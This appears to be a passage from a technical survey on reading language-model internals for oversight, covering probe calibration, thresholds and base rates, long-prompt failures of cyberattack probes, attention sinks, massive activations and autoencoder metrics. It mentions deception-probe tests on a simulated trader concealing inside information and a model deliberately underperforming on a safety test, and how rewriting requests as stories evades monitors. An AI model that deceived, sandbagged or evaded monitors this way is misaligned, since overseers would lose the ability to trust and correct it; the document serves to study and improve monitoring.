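Papers on probes usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a deceptive reply, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying the probe's weights by five changes the scores but not the AUROC. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence that a reading of 0.97 means a 97% probability.

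In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model tuned to predict news events, which ends each forecast by writing down a probability that the forecast is right. They trained a probe on the model's layer-21 activations to estimate the same probability, and compared the two on 3,020 forecasts. The probe and the written figure ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model wrote 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it wrote 0.75, it was right 44% of the time.

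Calibration also depended on how the probe combined the activations of many tokens. Attention probes, which take a weighted average, ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes, which record how activations vary together across the text, ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated.

In a further test, on competition mathematics, the best method for ranking answers was again not the best calibrated. For a version of the model Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than any alternative, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865. But the model's stated confidence, after recalibration, had a lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The probe is therefore the better choice here for deciding which answers to check first, while the recalibrated confidence suits an overseer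 who needs a probability for a cost calculation.

A probe's calibration also depends on the population it is tested on. The forecasting probe's calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports questions from a source outside the training data, and to 0.140 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera. The probe was still better calibrated than the written figure on both sets.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes to estimate whether a language model judging other models' answers has reached the right verdict. The training loss was the squared gap between reading and outcome, which rewards calibration directly. With Llama 8B as the judge, the calibration error on held-out verdicts about correctness was 0.075 for the probe and 0.174 for the judge's own stated confidence. On RewardBench, an easier set of questions, the order reversed, with errors of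 0.145 for the probe and 0.038 for the stated confidence. Training on hard questions had made the probe's readings cautious, and they stayed too low on easy ones. The judge's stated confidence was usually too high, but on easy questions the judge was right often enough to nearly match it.

AUROC can also make a probe look better than it is, because it averages over every possible cut-off, including many that nobody would use. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether their probes could detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, where a mistake might cause serious harm. The mean AUROC on six datasets was about 0.92. But with the cut-off set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The probe scores were also mostly too low, by an amount that varied with the dataset. So to find the least certain cases, the team took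 those closest to the probe's median score instead of 0.5.

### Setting the threshold on ordinary data

Readers can avoid the problem of scale by ignoring the probability and comparing each score with scores from cases known to be harmless. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues did this for deception in Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They built one training set from contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another from simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, including a simulated trader that conceals its use of inside information and a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

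The researchers set the cut-off at the score that only 1% of replies in chat data unrelated to deception exceeded. At that cut-off, their probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive replies. An alarm means that the reply scored higher than 99% of ordinary chat. This stays true if the developer changes the length of the probe's weights, for example by multiplying them by five, because the cut-off moves with them.

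The percentage of alarms that are correct also depends on how common deception is. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and that the probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million replies, 1,000 are deceptive and 999,000 are honest. The probe raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.7% of its alarms are correct. If one reply in ten were deceptive, 91% of the same probe's alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

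The same calculation applies to a displayed probability. Suppose a probe is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the replies are deceptive, and it gives one reply a reading of 0.97. The odds that the reply is deceptive are 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. If the probe is then used where only one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, the odds for the same reading shrink by a factor of 999 to roughly 1 to 31, a probability of 3%, but the screen still shows 0.97. Test sets with equal classes are common (McKenzie and colleagues balanced theirs deliberately), so this is a practical source of false precision. An overseer who knows the new base rate can correct for it by subtracting ln 999, about 6.9, from the raw score, provided that the probe's scores within each class, deceptive and honest, are distributed as before.

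Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that their probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception rather than an intention to deceive. A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate on unrelated chat could therefore have a much higher rate on a service where people discuss fraud, fiction or poker. They conclude that current performance is promising but insufficient as a robust defence.

### From short prompts to long ones

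A difference in prompt length between testing and deployment is easy to overlook, and it can make a probe fail almost completely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes for the Gemini 2.5 Flash model that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones takes far more computing resources. They chose each threshold on separate validation data by minimizing a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on everyday use counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They made the long test prompts by surrounding requests with code from public repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

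| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of the maximum from each of 20 scoring heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

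The plain average fails because it normalizes the total score by dividing it by the number of tokens. Suppose that a harmful request of 200 tokens has an average raw score of 4 and that ordinary code scores −1. By itself, the request gets a reading of 0.98. With 900,000 tokens of code around it, the average falls to −0.999 and the reading to 0.27, the same to two decimals as for the code without the request. The probe still responds as strongly to the harmful tokens, but the division hides them. The probe itself therefore produces false negligibility, before a designer chooses any colours or the number of digits to display.

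With attention weighting, the problem still occurs, but only in longer prompts. The weights come from a softmax over tokens, so they add up to one regardless of the prompt's length. If each request token gets 1,000 times the weight of each code token, the request receives 98% of the total weight in a prompt with 5,000 tokens of code, but only 18% in one with 900,000.

Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because longer prompts are more likely to set off false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 500 tokens sets off a false alarm 0.05% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues got better results by averaging over short windows and taking the highest average, which keeps a single outlying token from deciding the result and doesn't dilute a short request.

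Training directly on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost. Neither solution worked for every other kind of change in the input. The windowed probe, which the team chose for further experiments, missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. A threshold chosen on one kind of input may therefore not work on another, and an overseer whose display shows only a score and a fixed alarm line cannot tell from it that the input has changed.

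### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can rank inputs perfectly and be perfectly calibrated without reading anything that the rest of the model uses. Training fits the probe's weights, w, to predict labels, and does not test which parts of the activation the rest of the model depends on. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example. Suppose two entries of an activation always have the same value, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first entry predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing that entry does not change the output.

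Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized open language model. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and gave it factual claims, on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, to label "True" or "False". A probe on layer 20 distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then applied a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to the same activations and ranked the features in two ways: by how well each feature's direction lines up with the probe's weights, and by how steeply the difference between the "True" and "False" logits changes with the feature's strength. The top 16 features in the two rankings had only 2 in common.

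The team next removed sets of 16 features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed, over five runs of 600 statements each. They also measured how far the probe's raw score moved, as a fraction of its size.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 with the steepest effect on the logits | 5.4% | 0.06 |
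| 16 ranked high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 at random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features best aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the length of the residual stream vector, and those ranked high on both lists made up 5.7%. Editing the first set was therefore the larger intervention, but it changed half as many answers. Ideally the sets would match in size, but here the mismatch favours the set with the weaker effect. The model answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it. An overseer who explained this probe by listing its most heavily weighted features would be highlighting parts of the model that have fairly little effect on its answers.

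The result is narrower than the paper's title. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model uses something that lies along it. The 16 features chosen by combining alignment with typical strength changed nearly as many answers, and they also moved the probe's score the most. Ranking features by weights alone, which ignores whether a feature is ever active, failed. This fits the earlier ablations on Pythia-410M, where the size of a feature's activation was a fairly good guide to its effect. The edits did not make the model honest. In a separate count of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues stress that most of their evidence comes from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task.

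They had a further reason to distrust lists of heavily weighted features. When they considered using an ordinary logistic probe, they found that its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whatever the strength of regularization, but its most important features changed. The unregularized probe shared about 23 of its top 30 features with the most lightly regularized version and about 4 with the most heavily regularized one.

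Guo and colleagues measured the gap more broadly, using GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with a sparse autoencoder for each. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals, birthplaces and occupations, finding antonyms, continuing patterns and doing simple arithmetic. The probe was a linear regression that predicted the log probability of the right answer from the score of one feature's direction at the last token. Its slope predicted how much the output should change when the feature changed by a given amount. The researchers compared this prediction with the actual change when they altered the feature, and with a second prediction from the model's gradients.

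The probe's forecasts were far too large. For features selected by a statistical importance test, the effect calculated from gradients was typically 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe's slope, depending on the model, so the slope was about 20 to 35 times too big. For features selected for their large slopes, the slope was about 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step. One would expect such a gap from picking the most extreme values, which is also how a dashboard chooses its "top features".

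The probe's forecast also often got the direction of the effect wrong. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the probe's forecast had the right sign in 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for the gradient forecast. The probe scored below chance partly because Guo and colleagues count a forecast of zero as a miss, just like a forecast with the wrong sign. For GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the features had a forecast of zero or nearly zero. Almost all of these features were active only at earlier tokens, which the probe didn't read.

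Their analysis attributes the rest of the gap to several causes. Features and token positions vary together in ordinary text, so the slope for one picks up the effects of others, as in the example with two equal entries. The output may also respond nonlinearly, in which case the slope across many prompts differs from the slope at any one of them. Ablation adds a third cause because it removes more on some prompts than on others, and the prompts where it removes most may be those where the model is most or least sensitive. More observation cannot, in general, show how a model will respond to an edit, because two models can give identical outputs on every activation that ordinary prompts produce and still respond differently to an edit that creates an activation those prompts never produce.

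In one of their cases, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that the importance test ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the finding but is not additional evidence for it.

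Gradients also have limits. They describe the effect of small changes, and they predicted the effect of steering poorly when Guo and colleagues pushed a feature to five times its highest observed strength. In the deception experiment, the features with the steepest gradients changed even fewer answers than the features best aligned with the probe. Predicting effects from gradients takes little compute, so it is useful for choosing which interventions to run, but researchers still need to run them.

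### When a correlation is enough

A probe can still serve as an alarm, which needs only a reliable correlation, and the forecasting study supports that use. Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the model's prompt, or inserted a fabricated one, and recorded how the forecast changed in 1,792 cases. The probe's reading moved the same way as the forecast 84% of the time. In 107 of these cases, the forecast changed but the model's written reasoning gave no hint of it, and the probe's reading still moved the same way as the forecast in 79% of them. An auditor could use that signal without knowing whether anything in the model depends on the direction the probe measures.

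Probes suit this role best when an alarm leads to another check rather than a final decision. McKenzie and colleagues judged their probes unfit to act alone where false alarms would directly affect users. As a first filter, though, a probe is usable at false-alarm rates of 20 to 40%, where it catches far more of the high-stakes cases, and it takes about a millionth of the compute of a language model that reads each conversation. Kramár and colleagues used their probe alone for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. In both systems, a score only has to sort cases into a queue, so neither its scale nor its causal role matters much.

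The correlation also has to hold on the inputs the monitor will receive. A team can check this by labelling a sample from real use, and it may not need many examples. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes noticeably by adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting. The check is harder when someone is trying to evade the monitor. An attacker can rewrite a harmful request as a story, which keeps the harm but changes the features that usually come with it, and a correlation gives no protection against that. A probe would be harder to evade if it read something the model needed to carry out the request, so even the designer of a simple alarm has a reason to care whether the probe reads a cause of the model's behaviour.

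An overseer who wants to change the model needs more than correlation. Removing the features that a deception probe weights most heavily may lower the probe's score without changing the model's answers, and the display would then make the model look safer than it is. Guo and colleagues compared several rules for choosing features to edit, testing them on prompts not used in the selection. Sets chosen by gradients had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or by probe slope in every combination of model and task.

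## Attention weights and very large activations

The attention-weighted probe for cyberattacks missed short requests in long prompts because its weights had to add up to one. Attention heads in a standard transformer have the same constraint. People usually view these weights as a heatmap, where each row is a token the head is updating, each column is a token it can read from, and a brighter cell means a larger weight.

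### A bright cell with almost nothing in it

To update a token, a head compares a vector computed from that token, the query, with a vector from each available token, the key. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. The head then outputs

y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

Here aⱼ is the weight on token j, and vⱼ is that token's value vector, which holds the content the head copies from the token. The length of a token's contribution is its weight times the length of its value vector. The heatmap shows only the weight.

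Suppose a head reads a sentence that contains a person's name and puts most of its weight on the first token:

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Contribution | Weight without the first token | Contribution without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | none | none |
| The name | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All others together | 0.15 | 1 | up to 0.15 | 0.75 | up to 0.75 |

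On the heatmap, the first token has 16 times the weight of the name, but the name contributes two and a half times as much to the head's output. An overseer who concludes that the head mainly passes on information from the first token has made an error of false prominence.

Deleting the first token still changes the output a great deal. Softmax rescales the other weights to add up to one, which divides each by 0.20 and makes each remaining token's contribution five times larger. If a researcher keeps the weights and sets the first token's value vector to zero, the output changes by only 0.04. The first token matters here because it reduces the weight on the other tokens, not because of its content.

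### An earlier dispute

Researchers argued about what attention weights explain long before they understood this pattern. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) searched trained text classifiers for weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found some. Such weights can exist because moving weight between two tokens with similar value vectors leaves the output almost unchanged. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the search had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, so it could return weights that the trained model would never produce.

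Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. In the example, this replaces 0.80 and 0.05 with 0.04 and 0.10, which reverses the order. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the fact that the length of a head's output is at most the sum of the lengths of the contributions. A short contribution therefore can't change the head's output much, but a long one may also have little effect, because contributions that point in opposite directions cancel.

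### Attention sinks

The first token in the example is an attention sink, a token that receives heavy weight whatever the text is about. A head has to place its full weight somewhere, even when no token is relevant to it. The first token is convenient because every later token can read from it, and in many models it only marks the start of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues of a model with 15 billion parameters, which put 46.7% of its attention on the first token on average and 83% in one layer. The paper also describes work by Xiao and colleagues on models that process a continuous stream of text and keep only recent tokens in memory. The models' predictions collapsed when the first few tokens dropped out of memory, and recovered when the researchers kept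 four of them.

The value vectors of sinks are short, but not always short enough to ignore. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, in five models, the sink's value vector was typically between 0.05 and 0.30 times as long as others in the same head. If those others have length 1, a sink with a weight of 0.80 contributes between 0.04 and 0.24, while all the other tokens together contribute at most 0.20. The sink's value vectors also tended to point slightly away from those of other tokens, so they were not random noise around zero.

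If sinks form because heads can't attend to nothing, they should shrink in a model whose heads can. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, tested this by adding a learned term to the softmax denominator. The term acts like an extra token whose value vector is always zero, so any weight assigned to it adds nothing to the output. Wang trained matched models with and without the term, and also measured gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that has the same feature.

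| Model | Attention on the first token | Length of its value vector, relative to others | Attention on nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, standard | 6.0% | 0.42 | not possible |
| 124 million, with the option | 0.5% | 0.99 | 31% |
| 350 million, standard | 11% | 0.36 | not possible |
| 350 million, with the option | 0.7% | 1.01 | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b, layers that read only nearby text | 0.3% | 0.98 | 48% |

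With the option, the sink nearly vanished and the first token's value vector returned to ordinary length, but the models' predictions improved only slightly. Two models of nearly equal quality can therefore produce very different heatmaps. In six of the gpt-oss-20b layers that attend to the whole text, the first token still received 9 to 17% of the attention, and its value vector was 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as usual. A bright first column in those layers therefore indicates content.

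Training itself may also favour concentrated attention. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a simplified head in which training adjusts the scores and the value vectors together. It proves that training with a standard classification loss drives all the weight onto one token, even though many spread-out sets of weights could have solved the task. In the paper's experiments, a small transformer trained to continue repeated patterns formed a sink with softmax but not with two alternatives. If so, a bright column doesn't necessarily mean that the task required the head to focus on anything.

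### Hiding the sink from the picture

A designer who finds the first column distracting may leave it out and rescale each row to add up to one. The name in the example then appears with a weight of 0.25. A head that has no sink and actually gives the name 0.25 would produce the same row, although its contribution from the name is 0.50 instead of 0.10. Rescaling therefore makes a nearly inactive head look like an active one. Printing the total weight left after removing the first column, here 0.20, beside each row would distinguish the two heads.

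Models that can attend to nothing create the same problem without any decision by the designer. Wang notes that a widely used implementation of gpt-oss-20b discards the column for "nothing" after softmax, so the weights it returns add up to less than one. If a head puts 48% of its weight in that column, software that rescales the row to add up to one will multiply every visible weight by about 1.9.

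### A few enormous coordinates

Attention sinks usually occur together with massive activations, which appear in displays of the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines these as values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, the vectors in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, an open language model, contained about 40,000 values with a median size of about 0.2. The four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. In this model, massive activations occurred only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

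Massive activations also stay nearly constant from one text to another. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the mean. A coordinate near the median averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. An auditor who lists the largest activations for a dangerous request will therefore see the same coordinates at the top as for a cake recipe.

Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

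| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The model depends on the massive activations but not on their small differences between texts, so they act as constants. A chart that makes them prominent correctly reflects this dependence, but their size gives almost no information about the particular input. Choosing a replacement value is also a problem in other interventions, but here the contrast between the two values reveals what the massive activations do.

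*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* covers a wider range of models and reports that, in some of them, suppressing certain massive activations does not make perplexity explode or accuracy collapse.

### From enormous coordinates to sinks

A normalization step inside the model links the two oddities. Before each attention layer, most current language models divide a token's vector by its length and multiply it by the square root of the number of coordinates. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, all of size 0.2. After normalization, each has size 1. If one coordinate is 3,000 instead, it becomes 64 and the others shrink to 0.004. The attention layer then receives almost no information about what distinguished that token from others.

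Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that tokens with massive activations become almost identical after this step. Their keys are therefore almost the same for every text, so a head can learn queries that reliably match them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced massive activations in several model families to one early layer, after which the direction of the affected vector barely changes. When they masked some coordinates of the attention input to make that direction vary more, the sinks weakened but did not disappear.

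Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately) adds to the vector of the beginning-of-text token. That vector normally becomes at least a hundred times as long as those of other tokens, but after the ablation it stayed within twice their length. The sinks also vanished. Normally, 85 to 100% of heads gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.3, but after the ablation none did. In some other models, massive activations build up in several stages, and the researchers had to ablate every stage to completely remove the effect on the model's representations.

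This shows that the sinks in LLaMA3 8B depend on its massive activations, but not that every model must have both. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. Their sink ratio is, roughly, the share of heads that attend heavily to a sink.

| Training variant | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
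| Standard design | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Normalization moved to queries, keys and layer outputs | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| A gate on each head, computed from the current token | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |

The second and third variants kept their sinks with only small activations. The variant trained on long contexts had few sinks and the largest activations. The gates multiply a head's output by a learned factor, which gives the head another way to contribute nothing, and they removed both the sinks and the large activations. All five models predicted text about equally well. Rizwan and colleagues report a similar separation in the work of Qiu and colleagues, where one gate shared by all heads shrank the massive activations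 but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of gating themselves, but their models had only about a million parameters.

The two sets of results are compatible because an ablation shows what a finished model relies on, while a retrained model can learn another solution. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also questions whether massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that the two jointly limit how much information tokens exchange. An overseer therefore shouldn't use the size of the largest activation to estimate how strong a model's sinks are. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned off weight decay, a standard training technique that keeps weights small, the largest activation more than tripled, to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell to 33.8%.

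### What outliers do to a shared scale

Massive activations can also hide the differences between most other values on a display. Suppose a developer draws the LLaMA2-7B values as a heatmap whose 256 colours run in equal steps from 0 to the maximum of 2,622. Each colour covers a range of about 10. The hundredth-largest value is 10.6, so all but about 100 of the 40,000 values get the darkest colour. A value of 1.1, which is larger than 99% of the others, looks the same as zero.

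Capping the scale at 1.1 would make the ordinary values distinguishable but give 1.2 and 2,622 the same colour. A logarithmic scale avoids this, as in the Matplotlib example, but makes the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 look the same as the difference between 1 and 2.

A chart that shows only the ratio of the largest activation to the median can also mislead readers, by making a shrinking massive activation appear to grow. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that this ratio can rise during training while the largest activation shrinks, because the median shrinks faster. If the largest value falls from 1,000 to 900 and the median from 1 to 0.5, the ratio rises from 1,000 to 1,800.

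McClendon and colleagues also compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in the random seed used for training. None of the three largest coordinates in one version were among the three largest in either of the others. A side-by-side chart of two such models would therefore show the largest differences in coordinates whose positions were determined by chance during training.

### Similarity scores near one

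Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It divides their dot product by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers use it to judge whether a model represents two words or sentences similarly.

Suppose two vectors share one coordinate of 100, and the rest of each vector has a length of 10. The similarity then depends very little on the rest:

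| Relation between the ordinary coordinates | Similarity without the shared coordinate | Similarity with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated (perpendicular) | 0 | 0.99 |
| Opposite | −1 | 0.98 |

The cosine similarity now ranges only from 0.98, when the ordinary coordinates are opposite, to 1.00, when they are identical. A display with one decimal place would show 1.0 across that range. An overseer comparing a model's internal states for an honest and a deceptive reply could conclude that the states are nearly the same, even if every ordinary coordinate had changed sign. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work by Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that a few such "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity of word representations in language models.

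### One direction takes nearly all the variance

Activations have too many coordinates to plot, so researchers often summarise them by principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, the second is the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. Massive activations can dominate the first component even though they are nearly constant from text to text, because they are present at a few tokens and absent at the rest.

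Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a bound on this effect for vectors whose average has not been subtracted. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. A single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first token's vector has length 1,000 and 99 others have length 10, M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900, so one direction accounts for at least 99%. A scatter plot of such data shows one remote point and all the other tokens in a tight clump.

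In the models where Delisle and Tan studied this problem, the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. They then examined how the problem affects sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a few learned directions. People commonly judge an autoencoder by variance explained, which is 100% if it rebuilds the activations perfectly and 0% if it does no better than guessing their average.

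Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, explained 99.96% of the variance. The first component held about 99.9% of it and was easy to rebuild. The autoencoders missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions, which Delisle and Tan call content. A third of the remaining 0.11% is only about 0.04% of the total, so a serious failure to capture content barely lowers the score. The score is correct for total variance, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a precise measure of how much of the model's information the features capture.

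Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, a vision transformer, the first component held 96.2% of the variance across image patches. The autoencoders left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3% of the variance outside that component.

### The most important features were the least reproducible

Autoencoder displays often begin with a list of the most important features. Delisle and Tan measured importance by ablation, setting one feature to zero in the rebuilt activation and recording how much worse the model predicted text. They then checked whether the top features also appeared in another autoencoder trained on the same data from a different random start.

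Their measure, the top-50 sharing rate, works as follows:

1. Take the 50 features of one autoencoder whose removal does the most damage.
2. Compare the direction of each with every feature direction in the other autoencoder.
3. Count a feature as shared if its best match has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
4. Report the shared features as a percentage of the 50.

In GPT-2, the features that mattered most were less likely to recur than features chosen at random. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in the other autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

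An autoencoder can build the dominant direction in many ways. In two dimensions, the vector (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), but also of (1, 3) and (1, −3), because the second coordinates cancel. The most common type of autoencoder in the study limits how many features can be active at once but not how strong they are, so training doesn't favor any one of these solutions, and each run produces a different one. If a researcher then removes (1, 1), the −1 in the second coordinate no longer cancels, which adds an error to the rebuilt activation. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

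The ranking was therefore based on real damage from interventions, but much of that damage came from how the autoencoder had divided one direction. A researcher who labelled these features as the main concepts behind a model's behaviour would probably get a different list after retraining the autoencoder.

To correct this, Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction from every activation, trained the autoencoder on what was left, and added the direction back before passing the rebuilt activation to the model. In the affected models, the top-50 sharing rate rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. They also got rates of 77.5–96% without retraining by excluding features even slightly aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking. This removed at most 4% of the features in use.

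The sharing rate relies on cosine similarity, which a shared dominant direction can raise, but a further experiment by Delisle and Tan suggests that this does not explain the matches. They kept the dominant direction but added a training penalty on strong features, which raised the sharing rate in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%. They then removed the dominant direction from the matched features and found that the penalty had also raised the average similarity of what remained, from 0.165 to 0.831, so the features had become more alike in the other directions too.

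The problem is common but not universal. Without any correction, sharing rates were about 90% in two Gemma-2 models, where the first component held 70% and 78% of the variance, and 96% in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where it held 11%. Some published autoencoders avoid most of the distortion because their developers normalized each activation or dropped extreme ones before training. Leaving out the first token is simpler. It cut the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

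Features that reliably appear in a ranking also may not be useful for controlling the model. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by patching five features from each top 50. This never worked with the original rankings in any of the three models, but after the bypass it worked in 7.1% of cases for GPT-2, 37.5% for Pythia-1.4B and 2.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The features in the corrected rankings also had much smaller individual effects. In GPT-2, removing one of the original top 50 increased the model's prediction loss by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.014 for one of the top 50 after the bypass.

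## Small components with large effects

Directions that account for a small share of the variance in activations can still have a large effect, because later layers can respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. A small share can therefore mislead readers even when no enormous direction inflates the total variance, as one did for Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Share of variance and share of length

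Researchers usually give the size of a component as a share of variance. For a single vector, this is the component's squared length divided by the vector's squared length. If the vector is the sum of two perpendicular components, their shares add up to 1. A component with 6.5% of the variance is about 25% as long as the whole vector, because √0.065 is about 0.25.

| Component's share of variance | Component's length | Length of the rest |
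|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 6.5% | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In a bar chart of variance shares, the bar for the rest would be 14 times as long as the bar for the 6.5% component. In a bar chart of lengths, it would be less than four times as long. Both charts are correct, but an overseer is more likely to dismiss the component after seeing the first chart.

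Variance shares are convenient because they add up to 100%, unlike lengths, but neither unit suits every purpose. A small push along a direction changes a logit in proportion to the push's length, while the resulting KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities is proportional to the squared length. The formula that predicted the effects of ablations in Pythia-410M also uses squared length, weighted by the output's sensitivity to each direction.

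### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether a small share of an activation can control what a model says. They worked at Anthropic, mainly on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a new tool called the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it reads a middle layer as a list of words. The logit lens skips the later layers, while the Jacobian lens replaces them with an average of their effects:

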